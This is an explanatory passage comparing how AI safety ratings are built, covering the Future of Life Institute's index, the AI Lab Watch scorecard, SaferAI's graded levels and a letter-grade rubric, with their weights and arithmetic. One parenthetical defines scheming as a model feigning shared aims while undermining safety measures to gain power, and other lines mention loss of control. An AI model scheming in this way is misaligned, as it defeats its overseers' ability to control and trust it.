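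The weakness was already visible in Meta's policy. One of the 29 items is whether the company states that such agreements cannot prevent someone from raising a safety concern. Meta scored 0 on it, while Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI scored 7. But Meta scored 10 on eleven other items, and in an average, a zero on this item counts no more than a zero on any other item in its category. A reviewer can decide that it matters far more because such an agreement could silence a critic.

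Some of the evidence on conduct, however, has little to do with AI. In one Google case, a sales employee claimed that the company had punished her for reporting a manager's sexual remarks to clients, and a judge dismissed her claims. Alibaba's main case is from 2021, when it fired a woman who had accused her manager of sexual assault. A reviewer might reasonably count these cases as evidence of how a company treats complaints in general, or set them aside because they aren't about AI safety.

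A lack of reported cases is even harder to interpret. Staff found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers saw "not much to evaluate", while others counted the lack of known incidents in the companies' favour. All three got an F for governance. It's possible that nobody at these companies has been punished for speaking up, that nobody has dared to speak up, or that the press hasn't found out.

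The quality scores have the same problem, because staff gave 0 whenever they had no information. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of the survey and scored 0 on all 29 items, but it might have either no policy or a fairly good one that it hasn't disclosed. When a company discloses nothing, its score reflects its lack of disclosure rather than the quality of its policy.

### Presence items and the value of a signature

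Although the panel's grades are adequacy judgments, some of the 37 indicators are simple presence items. Four of the ten on information sharing are clear examples:

- whether the company reported on its practices to the G7's Hiroshima process
- whether it signed the EU's code of practice
- whether it answered the institute's own survey
- whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe

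A fifth concerns the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, though this one is meant to cover whether they kept them.

The item on superintelligence has little to do with information sharing, since a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still refuse to support a ban it considers bad policy. The survey item is easier to defend, because answering the survey shares information. But a company that answers can benefit twice, once for taking part and again if its answers improve its grades elsewhere, as Google's did on whistleblowing. xAI did not answer this time, so staff used its answers from the previous edition to score its whistleblowing policy.

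The panel gave much less credit for signing safety commitments than a yes/no index would, where a signature would earn the full point. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety frameworks, and signing earned them only a small increase in that domain. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

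The discount is reasonable because a signature shows only that a company has made a promise, and this domain covers what the company has worked out in detail.

Every domain score below 0.7 is an F, so signing may have raised a company's score without changing its letter grade. The published grades don't show how large any increase was.

### Tracing a grade back to the evidence

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

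The lack of fixed weights makes a grade even harder to trace. Suppose two reviewers grade Halden on governance. They agree that it deserves an A for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a B for the policy's quality, a C for its legal structure and an F for its conduct. The first reviewer weighs these equally, gets 2.25 and gives a C. The second counts conduct for half, gets 1.5 and gives a D+. The two letters average 1.65, which is a D+. Halden would see the final letter and perhaps a comment about its conduct, but could not work out how much the F had lowered its grade.

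The same problem arises with the real grades. Meta's D+ for governance is lower than OpenAI's C, but the companies differ in legal structure, the domain's fourth indicator, as well as in their treatment of critics. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, while Meta is an ordinary company.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework is stranger because it rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for the detail in its new framework and its commitment to outside reviews, but readers can't check this without the individual grades.

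Some of the recommendations to companies are specific, such as the advice to OpenAI to stop executives from overriding its safety group. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word, although DeepSeek scored little more than half as high as the other two.

Small changes in the overall score deserve little attention. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, lowering four of their 42 grades by one step of 0.3 would account for the drop. The institute had also added two indicators and a new panelist, so the score could have fallen without any change at OpenAI.

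That drop lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C in the scorecard, though the text of the same report still calls 2.28 a C+. The C is consistent with the institute's other grades, which change only when a score reaches the next boundary. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ even though it is closer to the 2.7 needed for a B- than to the C+ boundary. The text also gives the highest grade for existential safety as a C-, but the highest in the table is a D+.

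### The case for discretion

The Future of Life Institute lets experts set the weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. Meta's non-disparagement agreement illustrates why this helps. With fixed weights, a company could make up for silencing a critic by publishing its policy and adding more clauses. A reviewer who sets the weights can conclude that the clauses are worth little if employees are afraid to use them.

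The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent, and accepts that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments. It also concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it chose indicators partly based on where it could find meaningful differences between companies. Important practices that leave little public evidence, such as a good safety culture, may therefore count for too little.

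Averaging reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous reviewer, but not of opinions that most of the panel shares. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. A panel with more sceptics might have given higher grades for existential safety based on the same evidence. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain anonymously would at least show where the current reviewers disagree.

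Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, since a company has less control over a model that others run and modify. But open weights also count in a company's favour on the grading sheets, as a form of access for outside researchers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release open weights too, and both rank above Mistral. A company that releases open weights can also still publish a safety framework.

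## How one assessor scores companies against an ideal

Zach Stein-Perlman did the scoring for AI Lab Watch himself. He worries that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, and he launched the site in 2024 with no funding or institution behind him. He listed actions that AI companies should take, collected public information on whether they were taking them, and gave each company a percentage. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining the site that September, so its scores describe the companies as they were in mid-2025.

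### The scorecard

Stein-Perlman groups his criteria into seven categories. AI Lab Watch had these scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
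| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

(A model is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.)

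The total is the sum of each category's score multiplied by its weight. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, for example, contributes 0.27 × 44, or about 12 points. Its safety research score contributes another 9.5, and the other five categories together contribute only 6.

The scores changed little before the site closed. In the final version, Meta and xAI had risen from 1% to 6% for risk assessment, and Anthropic was still at 44%.

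### Planning, from criterion to percentage

Under the planning category's demanding standard, a company should plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety isn't easy. The plan should cover how the company will test its own systems, make them safer, and use them to make the world safer.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman wrote that a responsible developer should discuss its situation, the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do in different circumstances, and its views on the risks. He thought that no company had done this, and said that Anthropic's essay on its core views did not qualify.

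The companies had published some relevant material by July 2025. For Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and a blog post in which the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes building many largely independent lines of defence to catch and correct a misaligned model. Google DeepMind had published a paper on the whole problem, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to pause development or deployment if its safeguards could not deal with a risk.

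All three companies would probably get the point on a presence indicator for publishing something about future risks. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. Google DeepMind probably leads partly because its paper covers more than a research goal and one employee's proposal do. OpenAI's zero is harsh but understandable, since it promised to stop without giving a plan for what to do next.

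Even Google DeepMind got only about a quarter of the marks. When the Future of Life Institute updated its evidence in November 2025, it found that Google DeepMind worked regularly on planning but had no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. The institute's panel had also been critical in July, when the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that no company had a coherent plan.

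Planning, however, has a weight of only 6%, so it hardly affects the total. Google DeepMind's lead of 12 percentage points over Anthropic in planning adds 0.7 of a point overall, while Anthropic's lead of 15 in risk assessment adds four. Stein-Perlman sets weights by how important a criterion currently is for safety and how much signal it provides. He might give planning a low weight because he thinks it matters less, or because a published plan is poor evidence of what a company will do. Readers can't tell from the weight alone how much each consideration contributed.

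### Why most scores were low

A score of 27% means that, in Stein-Perlman's judgment, Anthropic had done about a quarter of what he thinks a company should do, with more important actions weighted more heavily. The score does not measure how safe Anthropic's models were. Even 100% would not guarantee safety, because he says his criteria are not exhaustive and some important variables are hard to measure.

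The scores are low mainly because he judges companies by what much more powerful models will require. In his 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he argues that almost all the risk comes from future models. Current practices matter to him mostly as evidence of whether a company is honest, transparent and on track. It is much easier to stop customers from misusing a model, or ordinary hackers from stealing it, than to stop a government from stealing it or prevent harm from a misaligned model. He considers companies "much less on track" with the two harder problems.

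Two categories on these harder problems, scheming and extreme security, make up a third of the total score, and no company scored above 8% in either. But leaving them out would raise Anthropic's total only to about 40%, so they don't fully explain the low totals.

In risk assessment, the three leading companies are far ahead of the other four, none of which scored above 1%. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap that month, with only three of the seven companies it assessed reporting substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. But Stein-Perlman, who had argued in June that *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, doesn't give companies full marks just for publishing test results.

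Companies may also lose some marks because of secrecy, since he scores them on public information. A company that prepares well for theft by a foreign government has good reasons not to publish the details.

### What safety requires and what companies already do

A rater could instead compare companies with the best current practice. SaferAI calculates something like this alongside its ordinary scores, by taking the highest score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 51%, while the median company scores 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

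The same calculation for AI Lab Watch, using the best score in each category, gives only 29%. Using individual criteria would probably give a somewhat higher figure. If 29% counted as full marks, Anthropic would score about 93%, Google DeepMind just over 70% and OpenAI just under 60%. A journalist could then report that Anthropic was nearly perfect, even though nothing about the companies had changed.

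One advantage of a standard based on industry practice is that a company can hardly call a measure impossible if a competitor already takes it. But the standard falls when the whole industry gets worse. If every company dropped its promise to pause, none would lose marks for lacking one, whereas all of them would under an ideal standard.

Scoring against an ideal also lets an assessor recognize that a document has improved but is still inadequate. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Stein-Perlman called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in his newsletter *AI Lab Watch*. Comparing the new framework only with the old one would have shown the improvement but not the inadequacy.

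But an ideal standard depends on someone's theory of what safety requires, and researchers disagree about that. It can also be so demanding that most companies get nearly the same score. Six of the seven got 2% or 3% for preventing scheming, so a reader can tell that all six had done very little, but not which was worst.

Some raters avoid choosing an ideal by holding companies to their own promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments the companies made in 2023, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Those commitments required much less than Stein-Perlman thinks is necessary, so OpenAI could keep most of them and still get only 17% from him.

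### Objections to the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a place to gather information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. He added that more cautious alternatives would leave out a lot of real information. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, defended the numbers, saying that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas a table directs them to the places where companies differ most.

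This is a good defence of including numbers, but people who see only the total in a news story won't use it as a guide to anything. Stein-Perlman warned on the home page that he endorsed the words more than the numbers, and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were "largely judgment calls".

Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but thought it silly to give scores based on guesswork. He also asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% means, and nobody in the thread answered him. The top of the scale is fairly clear, since a company with 100% would be doing everything on the list, but a score in the middle can mean different things. Halden, the invented company, might get 50% for planning with either an excellent plan for its own systems and nothing on making the world safer, or a mediocre plan for both.

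The charge of guesswork is easier to test for the weights than for the scores within each category, because checking the scores means reassessing the evidence. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would still come first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. Planning would have to count for about 39% of the total, instead of 6%, before Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic. A reader who rejects Stein-Perlman's weights can therefore still accept most of his ranking.

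A commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, raised a more technical objection to the first version, from 2024. The commenter thought it penalised companies for releasing their models' weights, although open release was not clearly bad. Another reader disagreed at first, but called the problem a bug after rereading the criteria.

The main criterion on deployment allowed a company to release its model's weights if it named a test result that would make it stop releasing them. A company could also meet the criterion by keeping the model on its own servers. But other criteria required measures such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't impose on people who download the model and run it themselves. A company that released weights could therefore lose marks on these criteria even if it had good evidence that its model was harmless.

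Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw but doubted that fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested also giving credit to companies that showed they were ready to check identities and named the level of risk at which they would start. This would be fairer to companies whose models are not yet dangerous, but it would let them earn marks partly for a promise. The reader who had called the problem a bug was uneasy about that and insisted that only a demonstration should count for security.

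The 2025 version partly avoids the problem. Its misuse category covers models that customers access through the company's servers, and companies have to prepare for when those models can enable catastrophic harm.

### What a single assessor gains and loses

One person can apply the same reading of a criterion to every company, while a panel's average may combine seven different readings. On AI Lab Watch, readers could click on any score to see details about the company. The weights were also public, and after a reader of the first version asked to experiment with them, Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet that people could copy and change.

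He also had time to follow the companies more closely than most panelists with other jobs could. Between 2024 and 2025 he wrote about the companies' commitments, tests and lobbying, and examined the legal documents behind the trust that is meant to help oversee Anthropic.

The main drawback of having one assessor is that nobody else has to agree with a score before it goes online. Stein-Perlman asked friends for advice but was free to ignore it. The commenter from the Center for AI Safety thought the first version focused too heavily on AI systems escaping human control. That version gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) as for red-teaming. A panelist with different priorities might have challenged that weighting before publication.

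An assessor sometimes can't correct a score even when he agrees with the criticism. The commenter from the Center for AI Safety also thought that Google protected its models better than Anthropic and OpenAI did, contrary to the scores in the first version. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but said he couldn't find objective criteria to capture it using public information. A panel would have the same difficulty with the evidence, but its members could adjust their grades for what they know about the industry.

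The work also depended on one person continuing it. When Stein-Perlman launched the site, he asked for help finding an institution to house it. In his closing notice he wrote that he might return or hand it to someone else, but Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory page for his newsletter, lists no issue after September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, has published two more editions of its index since then.

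## Partial credit and rating levels between yes and no

Readers may not know what a score of 37% means unless the rater explains it. A rater can do this in advance by defining a few levels between yes and no and writing down what earns each one. SaferAI scores safety frameworks this way, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have proposed a similar scale of letter grades.

### How levels can reverse a ranking

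Suppose a rater scores two companies on a list of ten items. Halden, the invented company, barely meets all ten, while a rival meets six very well and omits the other four. The rater first scores each item yes or no, then on a scale from 0 to 4, where barely meeting an item earns 1 and meeting it very well earns 4.

| | Halden | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 10 × 1 = **10 of 10** | 6 × 1 = **6 of 10** |
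| 0 to 4 | 10 × 1 = **10 of 40** | 6 × 4 = **24 of 40** |

The reversal doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If barely meeting an item earns *a* points and meeting it very well earns *b*, Halden leads only when 10*a* > 6*b*, that is, when *a* is more than 60% of *b*. This holds on a yes/no scale, where *a* equals *b*.

A rater could also put the rival ahead by keeping the yes/no scale and raising the pass standard until all of Halden's disclosures fail. The rival would then win 6 to 0, but Halden would tie with a company that had disclosed nothing. The longer scale separates all three companies.

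Whether the rival deserves to rank higher depends on which items it left out. If one of the four missing items is a policy on when to stop a release, six excellent answers on other subjects may not make up for it, and readers can't tell this from either total.

### SaferAI's seven levels

SaferAI scores each of its 65 criteria at one of these levels:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company doesn't mention the subject |
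| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information, with some sign that the company has started thinking about how to do it |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing silence from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. The level descriptions are the same for every criterion, so each criterion also has its own checklist of what a framework should contain.

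One researcher gave the initial scores for most of the criteria, and a second gave those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. This is a weaker check than the FMTI's, where two people score each item independently, because a reviewer who would have chosen 25% may let a colleague's 50% stand. But SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can challenge individual scores.

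The criteria belong to four groups, each worth a quarter of the total, and SaferAI weights the criteria within each group. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces part of SaferAI's table from July 2025, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the known risks and 10% for explaining why it left some out. These two criteria count equally, so they average 30%. Together they make up 40% of the group on identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total:

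> **0.25 × 0.40 × 30 = 3 points out of 100**

In the same table, OpenAI scored 10% for the expertise of the staff who look for unknown risks. That criterion is about 1% of the total, so the score added about a tenth of a point. A company would raise its total much more by expanding its list of known risks, which counts for 5%.

On some criteria, a company can reach the same objective in two ways, and SaferAI takes the higher of the two scores instead of averaging them. For example, a company can test its models rigorously itself or have outsiders do it.

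### One criterion applied to two frameworks

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. One of SaferAI's criteria requires a company to define its tolerance for every kind of risk it covers, either in numbers or in words. For biological weapons, the definition might be a number of deaths or a description of an event the company would consider unacceptable.

Google DeepMind writes that its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but doesn't define those terms. It also declines to set a tolerance for the risk from misaligned models, because it says its thresholds for them are only exploratory. SaferAI scored this 10%.

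For each kind of risk, Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it "must strive to prevent". One is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". A reader can at least picture this outcome and ask whether a given model would make it possible. Meta got 75%, the highest score on this criterion.

The gap between the two companies seems fair, but xAI's score is a less obvious case. xAI sets its limit at more than 100 deaths, or losses above $1 billion, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an attack with weapons of mass destruction. This is more precise than anything in Meta's list, but xAI got only 50% because it set no limit for losing control of a model. The criterion covers all risks, so completeness can count for more than precision.

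A yes/no item would lose much of this detail. Eight of the twelve companies scored at least 25% on the criterion, and three scored at least 50%. If the pass mark were 25%, Meta would get the same point as companies with far vaguer tolerances. If it were 50%, companies that had made a partial attempt would get the same zero as Google DeepMind.

Meta's 75% is still generous, because a list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how much risk of them Meta would accept. A separate criterion requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions, without giving a probability. Meta also got 10% for hoping to encourage research on how to quantify risks and benefits, although it gave neither a severity nor a probability.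 The scale has no level between 0 and 10%, or between 10 and 25%, to reflect this difference.

Meta's combined score on SaferAI's criteria for setting a risk tolerance is 22%, OpenAI's is 16% and xAI's is 13%. Almost all the other companies score below 10%.

### The scores of the twelve companies

These are the scores in the latest version of the paper by Stelling and colleagues:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
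|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
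| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Best practices combined** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** |

The Emirati company G42 came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

Some of the best practices combined in the last row come from companies that ranked near the bottom. Cohere came last overall but had the highest score, 75%, for ranking risks by how severe and likely they are. Naver got 90% for promising to test its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold.

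A company that combined the best governance practices of all the companies would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Combining best practices would help much less with analysing and evaluating risks, where the score would be only 39%. For example, no company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

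SaferAI has also published 51% as the overall score for best practices combined. The difference appears to come from the figure for analysing and evaluating risks, which the paper gives in different places as 39%, 30% and 28%. The four groups average 54% if that figure is 39%, and 51% if it is 28%. But 28% must be too low, because OpenAI alone scored 28%, and Google DeepMind and Meta both beat OpenAI on some of the criteria in that group.

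When SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, it judged the practices of all twelve companies to be weak or very weak, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Scores have also changed since then. On identifying risks, xAI's score rose from 5% to 22% and Meta's fell from 33% to 23%. xAI published a new framework that August, which could explain its rise. Meta's drop is harder to interpret. When a company updated its framework, SaferAI rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency, so a company's score could change even if its own framework had not.

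### Different promises with the same score

SaferAI has a criterion on whether a company will stop developing a model if it can't make the model safe enough. Four companies share the highest score, 50%:

- OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its most serious capability thresholds, but doesn't cover withdrawing a model that people already use.
- Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort, but used weaker language about release decisions.
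- Meta commits to stop if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

xAI's promise is clearly the weakest. It contains the word "may", which is supposed to lower a score, and Stelling and colleagues themselves call it heavily hedged. Part of the difficulty is that the neighbouring levels are 25% and 75%. A rater who thinks xAI's promise is somewhat weaker than OpenAI's must either halve its score or ignore the difference. Any scale with a wide middle will tend to collect answers there, since most real documents are neither silent nor excellent.

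Writing anchors for this criterion would probably be better than adding more levels, which would require raters to agree on what separates 50% from 60%. A company might get 25% if it may pause, 50% if it will pause at a named threshold, 75% if it also names who decides, and 100% if it also promises to withdraw released models and sets a condition for resuming. xAI would get 25% on this scale, and raters would have less room to disagree.

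SaferAI's general anchors don't always fit the scores either. xAI states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gives no detail. A bare mention like this should earn 10%, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its measures against theft, even though Meta's hope for better research had earned 10%. Anthropic got 100% for a schedule that sets the time between tests and requires new tests when the computing power used for a model increases. The schedule is very clear, but the anchor for 100% requires "exceptional depth, rigor, and forward-thinking", which doesn't suit a timetable.

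Some of the credit is for intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic each got 25% for their plans to develop ways of keeping more capable models under control, although neither gave details of how it would do so. The anchor for 25% covers a company that has "started thinking about implementation". Giving some credit for this is defensible, because a company that has publicly identified a problem is easier to hold to account than one that hasn't. But the level has no time limit, so a company can keep the 25% for years without solving the problem.

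The higher anchors also describe things that SaferAI can't observe. At 90%, implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", but the raters read only policies. Readers can easily take such wording literally. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) closely followed SaferAI's wording when it reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures "in an exemplary fashion".

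### What an average assumes about the levels

An average depends on the distances between levels, which SaferAI had to choose. Suppose Halden barely mentions four subjects, while its rival has a moderately good approach to one of them and doesn't mention the other three. On SaferAI's scale, Halden averages 10% and the rival 12.5%.

If the same seven levels are numbered from 0 to 6 instead, a bare mention earns 1 point and a moderate answer earns 3, so Halden has 4 points out of 24 and the rival has 3. Halden is now ahead, although neither company's levels have changed.

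One reason to prefer SaferAI's spacing to equal steps is that its small first step discourages companies from naming every subject and explaining none. With equal steps, a bare mention would earn a sixth of full marks, and a company could get a respectable score that way. But the size of the first step is still a decision about how much a mention is worth. A different reasonable decision could plausibly change the order of companies with similar totals, such as Meta and Google DeepMind, though it is unlikely to move Cohere above Anthropic.

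A rater can avoid the problem by publishing how many criteria each company has at each level, which doesn't require deciding how far apart the levels are. Halden would have four criteria at 10%, and its rival would have one at 50% and three at 0%. Readers would lose the convenience of a single number, but they could see that the two companies had done different things.

### A rubric with letters

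Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed judging frameworks with letters from A to F. Their rubric has seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators:

| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | 4 |
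| Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the people responsible have the resources and independence they need? | 2 |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | 2 |

Alaga and colleagues' proposal was early but not the first of its kind. In its 2023 exercise *AI Safety Policies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had scored companies' policies against practices recommended by the British government. Anthropic got 82% and Amazon 58%. Alaga and colleagues also name one earlier set of nine criteria, published by the Federation of American Scientists. They added descriptions of different levels of quality, so that a grader could distinguish a good framework from a mediocre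 one.

Most of the criteria require judgments of adequacy. To grade credibility, for example, an expert looks for a clear explanation of how each part of the framework would reduce risk, then for evidence that the explanation is true. The third indicator is whether other experts agree, which Alaga and colleagues consider weaker evidence because experts can be biased. An expert grading the credibility of Meta's framework would only start with its list of catastrophic outcomes, and would then have to decide whether Meta's tests would detect a model that could cause one of them and whether its safeguards would then work.

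The standard for credibility is an ideal, much like Stein-Perlman's, so a company could copy every current best practice and still do badly. Alaga and colleagues say an ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone could formally verify that they were safe.

Each letter grade combines three tests. To get an A, a framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave almost no room for improvement and show effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes". A B requires that it "mostly satisfies" the criterion, and a C requires that it satisfies "the core aspects". Alaga and colleagues accept that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. The three tests can also lead to different grades. Halden might have put enormous effort into a framework that still fails the criterion, and the rubric has no rule for combining an A for effort with an F for the result.

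The criteria can also conflict. A company that promises very little can keep its promises easily, so the weakness of its framework could raise its feasibility grade. This is one reason to distrust an average of the seven grades. Alaga and colleagues say that a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria would not be praiseworthy. If an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, that framework would average 2.86, or a B- on the Future of Life Institute's scale.

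They therefore recommend against giving an overall grade. For anyone who wants one anyway, they suggest multiplying instead of adding:

> **overall = (*w*₁ × effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × adherence) × (*w*₃ × assurance)**

Effectiveness covers credibility and robustness, adherence covers the next three criteria, and assurance covers the last two. In the example, effectiveness would be 0, so the overall score would also be 0, which is much more sensible than a B-. But the weights in the formula don't affect how companies rank, because doubling *w*₁ doubles every company's score. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to raise it to a power, for instance by squaring it.

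The paper contains grades only for five invented frameworks, and neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute took its criteria from the rubric.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study and an audit. The institute's panel resembles the survey, though it has seven experts and Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then grade again. This might settle disagreements that come from misreading a framework, though participants may also defer to the most prominent person in the room.

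### Levels that build on one another

Engineers have long used graded scales to assess how well organisations carry out processes such as software testing. An international standard, ISO/IEC 33020, has four ratings for how fully an organisation achieves each attribute of a process:

| Rating | Degree of achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% |
| Partly achieved | over 15%, up to 50% |
| Largely achieved | over 50%, up to 85% |
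| Fully achieved | over 85% |

The percentages still require judgment, since an assessor can't measure good management exactly. The capability levels are a more useful idea. Instead of averaging the ratings, the assessor uses them to place the process at a level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the process achieves its purpose. At level 2, the organisation also plans and monitors it. At level 3, it uses a standard version of the process across the organisation. To reach a level, the organisation must at least largely achieve the attributes of that level and fully achieve those of every level below it.

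Suppose Halden has an excellent company-wide procedure for testing dangerous capabilities, but the tests only largely do their job. Halden still stays at level 1. If the rating averaged the two, the procedure would make up for the tests.

SaferAI's anchors are worded like a maturity scale, but its averages let a strength in one area offset a gap in another. Google DeepMind, for example, has the highest score (50%) for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below its tolerance, but only 10% for defining that tolerance. On a maturity scale, the 50% wouldn't count yet, because a company can't show that a risk is below a limit it hasn't set.

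However, a strict ladder would put nearly all the companies on the bottom rung and hide the progress that some of them have made. It could work better if it were used alongside an average and only for steps that depend on each other. For example, a company has to define a risk tolerance before it can show that its risks stay below it, but it can do both without first publishing a whistleblowing policy.

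The larger obstacle is that a rating such as "largely achieved" describes what an organisation does, and an assessor normally needs access to its records and staff to decide on one. SaferAI has only the frameworks. The audit that Alaga and colleagues propose would provide more of this evidence, because auditors could interview staff, read confidential documents and watch the company run its safety tests. It would also take far longer than reading a framework, and the company would have to give the auditors access.

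## The same disclosures scored by different methods

Raters disagree partly because they read different documents. Scoring the same passage by all three methods shows more clearly what each one rewards. The two examples are the limit that xAI sets on acceptable harm and Anthropic's account of how outsiders tested its Claude 4 models before release. Where no rater has published a score for the passage itself, the scores below are labelled as estimates.

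### xAI's limit of 100 deaths

xAI's safety framework sets a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses from an attack, which could count towards the FMTI's indicator for risk thresholds. Wan and colleagues define these thresholds as the levels at which a company considers a risk unacceptably high, moderately high or low enough for normal use. For example, a company might refuse to release a model at the highest level and run extra safety checks at the middle one. Seven of the 13 companies received the point for this indicator, but xAI did not.

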